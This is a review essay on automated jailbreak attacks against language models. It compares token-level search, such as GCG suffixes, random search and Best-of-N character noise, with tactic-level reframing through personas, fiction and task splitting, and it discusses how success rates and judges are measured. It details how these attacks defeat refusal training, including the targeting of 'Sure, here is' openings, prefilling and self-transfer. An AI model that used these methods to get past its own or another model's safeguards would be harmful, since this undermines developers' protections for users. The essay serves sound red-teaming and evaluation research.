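# Token-Level Search and Strategy-Level Search in Jailbreak Attacks

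## What a jailbreak attack searches for, and how

A large language model is a program that extends text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before releasing a model to the public, companies train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or harassment. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce that content anyway. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, and they still write many of the best ones. Researchers have since built programs that search for jailbreaks automatically, mostly to find a model's weak points before attackers do. Between attempts, some of these programs replace a few tokens, while others recast the whole request, much as a person would.

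Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) explain in *HarmBench* that models learn to refuse through fine-tuning, in which developers continue a model's training on selected examples and people or other AI systems rate which replies are acceptable. The model learns to recognize a request as harmful and decline it. Many developers also filter the model's inputs and outputs. Refusal is therefore mostly a learned response to how a request reads, so a different wording of the same request may get through.

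Jailbreaking and prompt injection are separate attacks, although Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *SoK* that writers often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's developer, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the system reads, such as a web page, to turn the system against its user.

A second survey with the same short title, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describes a jailbreak in symbols. The attacker starts with a harmful request P that the target model, the model under attack, would normally refuse, and transforms it into a new prompt P′. The target replies with R, and a judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether R fulfills P. The judge never sees P′, because a heavily disguised prompt may no longer show what the attacker wanted. Many attacks add an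 attacker model, a language model that writes or revises the prompts.

An attacker's access to the target model limits which methods they can use. White-box access means having the model's weights and gradients, which show how small changes in the input would shift the output. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading replies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats access to replies plus the probabilities the model assigned to each possible token as a separate case, because an attacker can use those probabilities to measure progress even while the target keeps refusing. An attacker with only black-box access can also develop a prompt on an open model and try it on a closed one. If the prompt works there too, researchers call this transfer.

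### Attack success rates

Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which it succeeds within its budget, according to a judge. Changing the requests, the budget or the judge can affect the ASR about as much as improving the attack.

The requests mostly come from public benchmarks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench along with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that changes a prompt one token at a time. AdvBench has 500 harmful strings, which the target must reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviors, written as instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found the behaviors repetitive and counted 24 of 520 prompts that ask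 how to make a bomb. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts that the major providers' models refused and whose answers a reader can check. HarmBench is broader, with 510 behaviors, 110 of which come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses.

AdvBench is still in use. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) ran GCG for 150 steps against a model built from Llama 2, using 50 behaviors each from AdvBench and HarmBench. The attack succeeded on 54% of the AdvBench sample and 44% of the HarmBench sample. That gap is only five requests, too small to mean much, but a ten-point lead between two attacks would look substantial in a results table.

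Budget matters more. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an ASR usually counts the requests on which an attack eventually got through, and "eventually" can cover any number of tries. In one published comparison the winning method sampled 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising one. GCG, after its 500 steps of optimization, got a single reply. The reported rates were 0.89 and 0.31. If one try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability

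1 − (1 − p)^K

so a request that works one time in a hundred works 98% of the time over 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack. They sent it the plain requests from an earlier study, sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes the output very random, and got an ASR of 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 0.88 on the same model with about 50 tries, under a somewhat different judge. The resampling result is slightly inflated because some of the requests were mild, and a single plain try already succeeded 31% of the time. Even so, a method has to beat this baseline before its success can be credited to clever searching.

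The judge can also make results unreliable. Early studies used string matching. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of about thirty phrases, mostly apologies and refusals. This test counts gibberish as a success and a full answer that includes the word "illegal" as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under this kind of scoring, changing how many tokens the target generates could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

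Souly and colleagues measured the damage against human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, string matching overstated success by 0.48 on average. Their own judge is a language model with a rubric, and it computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. Its average error in either direction was close to zero. The rubric asks for a useful answer because a model can stop refusing and still produce nothing of value. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and the replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

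Better judges still give different results. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges on 596 human-labeled replies. A classifier trained for the job caught 97% of the real successes, and 84% of the replies it flagged were real. Replies flagged by three general chat models were about as likely to be real successes, but these models caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes. If half the replies in a set were real successes, the classifier would report an ASR of about 58%, and the weakest chat model would report less than 4%.

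Judge errors matter more when an attack has a large budget of tries. Best-of-N, an attack that resubmits a request with random changes to its characters, may make up to 10,000 tries per request, and over that many replies even a careful judge will eventually count a harmless one as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, found that Best-of-N gained disproportionately from such false positives and that four common judges often did little better than chance. The labelers saw only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample leans toward hard cases and excludes any successes that judge missed. The audit is still a good reason to distrust a high ASR that comes from thousands of tries and one automatic judge.

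### The four-step loop

Nasr and colleagues describe every attack of this sort, including those by people, as the same loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them, selects some, and updates whatever produces the next candidates.

| Attacker | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Use gradients to list promising token replacements | Probability the target gives to an unsafe continuation | Keep the best replacements | Put them into the prompt |
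| Reinforcement learning | Sample prompts from an attacker model | Reward based on the target's behavior | Favor high-reward prompts | Adjust the attacker model's weights |
| Search-based | Mutate earlier prompts, at random or with a language model | Classifier or judge model | Keep the high scorers | Refresh the pool of candidates |
| Human | Reframe, role-play, obscure the wording | Read the reply, or use a judge | Keep promising attempts | Rethink the approach |

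The first and last columns matter most for how programs differ from people. GCG uses the same rule to propose candidates at step 500 as at step 1, and only the prompt has changed. A person who has seen a target refuse three role-plays in a row will probably stop trying them.

### Swapping tokens and changing the frame

A candidate's neighborhood is the set of candidates that a search can reach from it in one step. A token-level search, which replaces, inserts or deletes individual tokens or characters, might change the harmless request *Explain how to bake rye bread* to *Describe how to bake rye bread*. It might also leave the request unchanged and alter a string of extra tokens at the end, which need not form words. If a step replaces one of twenty tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, as Llama 2's does, the step has about 640,000 possible results, all nearly identical to the current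 text.

A strategy-level search works on tactics, which are recognizable ways of recasting a request. Each step involves choosing a tactic, changing it, or combining it with another. Starting from a request for a rye bread recipe, the search might produce a prompt for a scene in which a baker teaches an apprentice to make the bread. Almost every word of the prompt is new, but the response would still contain the recipe.

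Attackers very often use four tactics. They ask the model to answer as a character who behaves differently than it does (a persona). They put the request inside a story, so that the model gives the information as part of the plot (fiction). They ask how something would work in an imagined situation (a hypothetical). They also divide a request into pieces that look harmless separately, then combine the answers (task splitting).

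Researchers have not agreed on a list beyond these. Rababah and colleagues sort human jailbreaks into three families: pretending, which covers role-play and research framings; shifting the model's attention with a different task, such as translation or running a program; and claiming special privileges. Xu and colleagues divide attacks by mechanism into seven types, which include automated attacks as well as human ones.

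Many papers, including Najmuldeen and Mousavi's, contrast token-level attacks with "prompt-level" attacks, which work on the meaning of the text and read as ordinary language. This second category is close to strategy-level search but broader, because it includes attacks in which an attacker model rewrites a story forty times without changing tactics. An attack can also be both token-level and prompt-level, as Xu and colleagues classify three of the attacks they list.

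### Where a search can go, and how well it looks

Local search worked extremely well on image classifiers. According to Nasr and colleagues, simple algorithms that used little compute broke defenses there far more effectively than any human could, and researchers then treated attacking language models as the same problem. But automated attacks on language models were slow, needed a lot of compute and were hard to tune, and expert humans routinely beat them, including in Nasr and colleagues' own tests.

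One explanation for why local search misses attacks that people find is that its neighborhood makes it hard to move between tactics. A search that can insert, delete and replace tokens without limit can turn any text into any other. But the path from the plain request about rye bread to the scene with the apprentice passes through a dozen or more broken sentences, few of which are likely to score better than the text before, so a search that accepts only improvements will stop early. A person can skip the bad attacks that lie between good ones in a single move.

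That claim is about which prompts a search can reach. How well it searches among them depends on the scoring, the selection and the budget. GCG evaluates 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find a suffix of twenty tokens. If it fails, it may have missed a better suffix, in which case the remedy is a better score or more steps rather than a list of human tactics.

In Zou and colleagues' paper, GCG's suffixes failed to draw some behaviors out of GPT-3.5. One author then reworded the failed requests by hand, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of the behaviors. The changes were simple rephrasings, some only a couple of words long, and a token-level search might have found them if it had been able to edit the request. GCG leaves the request intact by design. Its suffixes had also been optimized on other, open models, while the author could presumably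 see GPT-3.5's replies. The author therefore had both a larger neighborhood to search and better feedback, so the episode doesn't establish which of these advantages explains the success, or that human tactics are better than token search.

Separating the limits of an attack's reach from the limits of its search takes a controlled comparison. If an attack improves when it can propose new tactics, with the same judge and the same number of queries, then its reach was the limit. If it improves with the same tactics but better scoring or more queries, the weakness was in its search. Attacker models complicate this. A language model can in principle write any prompt in a single step, including personas and stories. In practice its output is repetitive, and a model that could write a hundred different framings may keep producing the same three.

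## 2013 to 2019: image attacks with and without a limit on the change

Researchers adapted local search for language models from attacks on image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a good classifier misname it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This definition does not limit the size of the change, but most researchers of the period set a limit, which affected both how they searched and what their results meant.

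### Attacks inside the limit

The attacker starts with an image x whose correct label is y and adds a change d. Under the most common rule, no pixel may move by more than e, so the allowed images form a small box around x. (Other rules, or norms, measure the size of d differently, for instance by summing the squares of the pixel changes.) Inside the box the attacker looks for the highest loss L, a number that rises as the classifier gets the image more wrong:

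maximize L(x + d, y), with every pixel of d between −e and +e

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use climbs the loss rather than descending it. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss. PGD moves every pixel by a fixed step a in the direction that increases it:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + a × sign(gradient of L at x(t)) ]

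The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, and Π moves any pixel that has left the box back to the edge.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used e = 8 and a = 2 for seven steps on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255. A pixel with the value 100 may therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. PGD starts from a random point in the box, say 103. Two steps up bring the pixel to 105 and then 107. A third would bring it to 109, so Π sets it to 108. If the gradient then reverses for one step because the other pixels have changed, the pixel drops to 106, and the last three steps return it to 108 and keep it there. A viewer would hardly notice the difference, but PGD adjusts all the other pixels in the same way, and the effects add up in the classifier.

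A search like this could easily get stuck on a low peak. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single test images. The peaks were far apart but almost equally high, so it hardly mattered which one the search reached. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

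### Why researchers adopted the limit

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to answer "dog". A small enough change doesn't affect the correct label, so nobody has to look at the altered images. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation, because each labeled image's label is applied to nearby images.

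The limit also made robustness measurable, because researchers could run the same attack with the same e on thousands of test images and report how many the classifier still got right. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that passing such a test was necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who established the measure, meant it as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. Researchers also had motives other than security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points to classifiers that beat people on ordinary images but do no better than random guessing under attack, which is worth understanding even if nobody would ever mount the attack.

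Mądry and colleagues built the attack into training. They looked for model weights θ that

minimize the average over training images of [ the maximum over allowed d of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) ran PGD on each training image and trained the network on the altered images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ordinary network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The robustly trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. Results were worse on CIFAR10, a set of photographs, where the robust network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training, and 45.8% under attack.

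Under this method, no allowed change will fool the network if the loss is small for every allowed change. PGD can't establish that the loss is always small, because it tries only some of the changes. The MNIST network's accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps with one starting point and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 starting points. A better search could lower it further. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defenses that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported, and they expected more such cases because computing a network's exact robustness is intractable in general.

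The promise also does not hold for changes larger than e. Accuracy on MNIST fell sharply once the changes slightly exceeded 0.3. Mądry and colleagues found considerable resistance to changes measured by the sum of squares, but Gilmer and colleagues cite later work in which Sharma and Chen fooled the same network with changes that were small under other norms.

### The case against the limit

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty defense papers that followed nearly the same rules, but they could not find one real product or service whose attacker would need an undetectable change. A common example in those papers was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that knocking the sign over is much easier, and that the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

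They proposed classifying attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
| Any input that seems genuine to a person | A voicemail that triggers a voice assistant |
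| Any input that carries the required content | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The norms are also a poor measure of what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a large change under any of them but is barely visible.

Gilmer and colleagues showed what robust training had missed by attacking Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its limit. When they altered only the background of each image and left the digit readable, the network got every image wrong. They then drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using the network's weights, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Raising the limit e would not have solved the problem, because a box big enough to contain the altered backgrounds would also contain images of other digits.

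Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, added the reservation that research on small changes can be useful basic science and may benefit security later. Gilmer and colleagues also conceded that clear, measurable rules had helped the field produce so much work. As a partial substitute for those rules, they suggested listing families of changes that preserve content, training on some and testing on the rest. The same test would suit a language model that has learned to refuse one set of jailbreak tactics.

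In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues designed a contest with no limit on how much attackers could change an image. Each defender would submit a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers, with full access to the model, could submit any picture. The defense would be broken if a panel of people all agreed that the picture showed a bird and the model confidently answered "bicycle". To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organizers required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The first defense to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

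The human panel replaced the limit on the change as the test of whether an attack was valid. Because people had to check every attack, each team could submit only ten a day. Before the main contest, Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up against three fixed attacks, and they expected many entries to pass it with defenses that would fail against any other attack.

Removing the limit on the change also made attacks harder to compare fairly, as *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) acknowledges. The paper adds that without a norm, it is unclear what a provable defense would mean. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) still described the problem as understudied, and *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate such attacks, begins by tightening a definition that earlier papers had left loose.

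### From pixels to prompts

A token-level search for jailbreaks resembles the image attack with a limit on the change, since both alter a given input a little at a time. Changing the tactic is more like filling in a digit's background, because much of the input changes while its content stays the same.

Programs beat people easily at attacking image classifiers, probably in part because the rules forbade visible changes. That excluded most of what a person might think of, and nobody can work out by hand how to adjust all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR10 photograph together. When Gilmer and colleagues looked at attacks without that rule, they found that people on Twitter had been fooling a phone app that detects hot dogs, one of them with a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Presumably few of these people knew any machine learning. It's therefore not surprising that the programs' advantage shrank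 when researchers moved to jailbreaks, where the attacker may write anything.

The analogy fails in several places, however. A jailbreak doesn't have to be inconspicuous, because the attacker sends it and there is usually nobody else to fool. A gibberish suffix is good enough unless the developer filters for it. Someone writing a jailbreak belongs in the last row of the table above.

Text also has no natural measure of distance. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while turning it into a story can replace nearly every word and preserve its meaning. The number of changed tokens therefore doesn't reliably show whether the meaning has survived. Limiting that number doesn't make the search small either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 possible suffixes of twenty tokens. The search also has to jump from one token to another, whereas PGD can change pixel values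 in arbitrarily small steps.

Image attacks and jailbreaks differ most in what counts as success. An image attack succeeds when the model gives the wrong label, and the limit on the change ensures that the image's original label is still the right one. Rando and colleagues point out that judging a jailbreak does not depend on the input in this way, because the model should never produce the harmful content, with trivial exceptions such as repeating harmful text that the user has supplied. A limit on the prompt is therefore not needed to decide whether a jailbreak worked, though it could still make attacks comparable.

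### A limit for text

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, proposed a limit for that purpose. Where an image attack must stay close to a particular picture, their rule requires a prompt to stay close to ordinary text. They counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other writing. The probability that one token follows another is then

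P(next | current) = count of the pair / count of the current token

with one added to each pair's count, so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. They slide a window of eight tokens along the prompt and compute its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is, from the seven pairs inside:

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

A prompt is allowed only if every window scores below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of natural text passes. The threshold is lenient, because a window would score 32,000 and still pass if all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely at every position.

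Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests, first without the limit and then with each attack adapted to stay within it. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Attack | What it changes | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Suffix tokens, by random trial, inside a fixed template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Suffix tokens, guided by gradients | 28% | 24% |
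| AutoDAN | A passage placed before the request | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | The whole request, rewritten by an attacker model | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Tokens added after the request | 10% | 10% |

The limit stopped almost all GCG and PRS prompts when the attacks were not adapted to it. Adapting them required little more than discarding any replacement that broke the limit. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that adapted token search beats attacks designed to write fluent text.

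PRS has a very large lead, but it also wraps the request in a template that the search doesn't change, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its success comes from the template and how much from the search. GCG has no template and leads AutoDAN by five points. The results show that an attacker model isn't automatically better than token search, at least with PAIR's setup and Mixtral as the attacker model.

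A stricter perplexity threshold blocks more attacks but also rejects more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that only 95% of natural text passed, PRS succeeded on at most about 25% of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 62% of the same requests under the lenient threshold. But even the lenient threshold rejected 29% of the HarmBench requests in German translation and 69% in Finnish, against 0.3% in English. When the target model itself measured perplexity, PRS still reached 62% but needed about four and a half times the computation.

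The limit again holds all attacks to the same rule, but it restricts token-level search much more than strategy-level search. A persona or a short story is ordinary text, so a strategy-level search can change tactics any number of times without coming near the threshold.

### Harder to evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that this is part of a wider decline in how well researchers can measure attacks and defenses. With images, automated search was strong enough that surviving it was evidence of robustness. With language models, they write, search over tokens comes close to random trial. If an automated attack finds nothing, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak.

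A defense that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful replies. Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so a second laboratory may be testing a different system under the same name.

Rando and colleagues propose separating two kinds of research. They consider it useful to show that a deployed model can cause real harm, even when "harm" has no exact definition. For scientific progress, though, they want narrow, formal problems like the old limit on pixel changes, and they mention jailbreaks restricted to a prefix of fixed length as a possible example. They acknowledge the view that researchers have moved on from toy problems because the real one matters more. Gilmer and colleagues' MNIST result is a good argument for that view, since the network that did best on the toy problem failed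 against a randomly drawn line. Rando and colleagues respond that researchers who can't solve the narrow problem are unlikely to solve the broad one.

Both points can be right about defenses, but a narrow rule has another drawback for comparing attacks. Twenty tokens at the start or end of a request leave plenty of room for a token-level search but hardly any for a story, so the rule would largely determine which kind of search does better.

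## 2019 to 2024: changing a prompt one token at a time

In early 2023, programs that attacked chatbots one token at a time mostly failed, and it wasn't clear whether the chatbots were robust or the programs weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two of these programs, ARCA and GBDA, on three open models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). Each program chose thirty tokens to try to make the model write a particular piece of abuse, one to three tokens long. When the thirty tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, neither of which had safety training. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that developers had trained to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

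To check how often the programs miss a solution that exists, Carlini and colleagues built problems with known answers. They took a fragment of Wikipedia text, put every possible short sequence of tokens in front of it (or a million random ones, if there were too many to try), and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. After "Barack", GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama", but if an opening bracket comes just before the name, it may write a closing bracket. For each fragment, they picked a continuation that turned up about once in a million tries and ran the attack programs to find any sequence that would produce it. Brute force had already found one such sequence, so each failure meant the program had missed an existing solution.

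ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The programs' failure on Vicuna was therefore hardly evidence of robustness. But Carlini and colleagues used only GPT-2, because brute force takes a lot of compute, and the continuations were harmless, so the test doesn't prove that thirty well-chosen tokens could have broken Vicuna.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured, but did not show, that a better program would succeed with text alone, because image attacks did succeed. Some language models also accept pictures, which they convert into vectors like the ones that represent tokens. The researchers used PGD, the standard image attack, with practically no limit on how much the picture could change, and got all four models they tried to write the abusive text every time. Text attacks are more constrained, because a picture can produce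 almost any vector, while a text prompt can use only the few tens of thousands that stand for tokens.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues published GCG about a month later, though most of its parts came from earlier work. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* traces it to 2019 work in which Wallace and colleagues found "universal triggers", strings that cause unwanted output when an attacker adds them to many different inputs. In 2020, a program called AutoPrompt combined gradients with trial replacements. GCG uses the same combination to improve a twenty-token suffix over 500 steps.

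A search like this needs a score that improves gradually, and one refusal looks much like another however close the prompt came to working. Zou and colleagues therefore measure how likely the suffix makes one fixed opening of the reply, a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. For the rye bread recipe, the phrase would be *Sure, here is how to bake rye bread*. The program feeds the model the prompt followed by this phrase and reads off the probability of each token in the phrase, t₁ to tₙ, a technique that researchers call token forcing. The loss is

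loss = −log [ P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁) ]

Suppose the phrase has eight tokens. A model that is about to refuse might give the first token, "Sure", a probability of 0.001 and each of the others 0.9, because they are easy to predict once "Sure" is in place. With natural logarithms, the loss is 6.9 + 0.7, or about 7.6. A suffix that raises the first token's probability to 0.5 cuts the loss to about 1.4.

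The method relies on a model continuing as it began, which Carlini and colleagues had also observed. Zou and colleagues scored a phrase that repeats the request, which keeps the reply on topic. If they had scored only the first token, a suffix that changed the subject and asked for a joke could also have scored well by making "Sure" more likely.

GCG next chooses which tokens to try. A token can be written as a list of 32,000 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a one in its own place and zeros everywhere else (a one-hot vector). The gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers estimates how the loss would change if a little of another token were mixed in. One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for all 32,000 tokens at all twenty positions. But text can't contain a mixture of two tokens, and replacing a token completely is a large change, so the estimate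 can be badly wrong. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens at each position.

It then makes 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy it picks a position at random and puts in a random token from that position's shortlist. It computes the true loss of all 512, keeps the copy with the lowest, and starts the next step from there. The numbers are:

| Quantity | Count |
|---|---|
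| Possible suffixes | 32,000²⁰, about 10⁹⁰ |
| Suffixes one swap away | 20 × 31,999, about 640,000 |
| Swaps on the shortlist | 20 × 256 = 5,120 |
| Swaps evaluated in one step | 512 |
| Swaps evaluated in 500 steps | 256,000 |

Each step therefore tests one in 1,250 of the available swaps. Testing all of them at every step would take 320 million evaluations instead of 256,000. The whole run tests about one in 10⁸⁵ possible suffixes.

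On 100 AdvBench requests, GCG got Vicuna 7B to comply with 99 and Llama 2 7B with 56, using a separate suffix for each request. GBDA, an earlier program, got them to comply with 4 and 0. GCG's suffixes also often worked on models it had not been run against, including closed ones.

### Random search inside a handwritten template

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) showed that token-level search doesn't need gradients. The attack starts with a suffix of 25 tokens, replaces a few neighboring tokens at random, and keeps the change if it raises the probability that the reply begins with "Sure". It runs for up to 10,000 steps and allows up to ten restarts, though one run is usually enough. Each step takes one evaluation of the model, so a full run takes about a twenty-fifth as many evaluations as a full run of GCG.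 The attack needs only the probabilities of the reply's first token, which OpenAI made available for its closed models in late 2023.

Besides the suffix, the prompt used by Andriushchenko and colleagues includes a long handwritten template around the request. The template is the same for every request and combines fictional and hypothetical framing with rules about how the reply must open and what it must not contain. Because the template already keeps the model on the subject, the search only needs to score a single token. They developed the rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, watching the probability of "Sure" to see which rules helped. This was also a search, but people did it by hand, adding or changing a whole rule at each step.

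Their third ingredient, self-transfer, uses a suffix that worked on an easy request as the starting point for harder ones. The table gives success rates on 50 AdvBench requests, counting only replies that GPT-4, as judge, gave the top score. R2D2 is a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. A dash marks a combination missing from the main results.

| Target model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
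|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, rewritten template | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2, general template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, template with an example | 90% | 100% | – |

The template's contribution varied by model. It accounted for all of the attack's success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but never succeeded by itself on the Llama models. It may still have helped there by bringing the model close enough to complying for the search to succeed. The main results don't include the search without the template, which would show whether it did. On Llama 2 7B, Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a success rate of 54% for GCG, which uses no template, and 50% for their template with random search. The optimizers differ, but these figures don't suggest that the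 template made the search much easier on that model.

R2D2 is the clearest case of the template mattering more than the search. It was trained to refuse requests with a suffix attached, and GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests in Mazeika and colleagues' tests. With the general template, random search and self-transfer together reached 12%. Andriushchenko and colleagues then switched to a template that shows the model an example of the behavior to imitate, and it reached 90% before any search. R2D2's training gave it little protection against changes to the structure of the prompt.

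Self-transfer changes only where the search begins, not the neighborhood or the score. On Llama 2 7B, it raised the attack success rate by 50 percentage points. The starting point hardly mattered for PGD, which is one reason a failed image attack was fairly good evidence of robustness. A failed token search is much weaker evidence, because a search from a better starting point might have succeeded.

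The search also depends on an accurate score. GPT-4 Turbo returned different probabilities when Andriushchenko and colleagues sent it the same query 1,000 times, so a step could look like an improvement by chance. Anthropic's Claude models returned no probabilities, which ruled out the search. But Anthropic let users write the first words of Claude's reply, a feature it calls prefilling, so an attacker could type the kind of opening that the suffix mostly serves to produce in other models. With the template and prefilling, the attack success rate reached 100% on every Claude model tested without any search, although Claude 2.1 took up to 100 restarts and about a fifth of the successes on it were errors by the judge.

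### Best-of-N: random changes without feedback

Random search checks whether its last change helped, but the method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) does not. It makes random changes to a request's letter order, capitalization and individual characters, sends it, and repeats this until a reply counts as harmful or it has made 10,000 tries. Every try starts from the original request, so the search stays close to that request and never builds on a promising candidate.

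On 159 HarmBench requests, this method had a success rate of 89% on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first 100 tries were enough to reach 50% on GPT-4o and 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Hughes and colleagues had people review every reply the automatic judge flagged, so their figures are more reliable than those of studies that relied on an automatic judge alone. They were lenient in counting any reply with relevant information as a success, even if it was incomplete.

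Sending the same request repeatedly can be a strong attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues showed with Llama 2. Hughes and colleagues therefore also sent the unaltered request 500 times. The altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often, depending on the model, so the changes matter. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* had earlier found that randomly splitting words into smaller tokens than usual raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Safety training seems to work less well on slightly unusual text.

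Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate followed a regular curve as the number of tries N increased:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

with a and b fitted to each model. From the first 1,000 tries on text they could predict the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points. This slow rise is a little surprising, because for a single request the chance of failing N times in a row shrinks exponentially. But a benchmark mixes easy and hard requests. The easy ones give way early and the hard ones hold out, which stretches the average curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) agrees that averaging of this kind can produce power laws but disputes that Best-of-N follows a clean one. It attributes a later switch to exponential growth, which other researchers had reported, to the limited size of the datasets. Presumably, once only the few hardest requests are left, the average behaves as they do. Forecasts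 far beyond the tested range are therefore risky.

When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful Best-of-N prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. The method mostly finds prompts that make a harmful reply more likely, then succeeds by chance. That is enough for someone who needs one answer, but it makes the successful prompts a poor starting point for further search.

Like random search, Best-of-N works much better when its random changes are combined with a tactic that people devised. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it needed about 6,000 tries to reach a 74% attack success rate. When Hughes and colleagues combined it with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, it needed 274 tries to reach the same rate.

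### What token-level search costs

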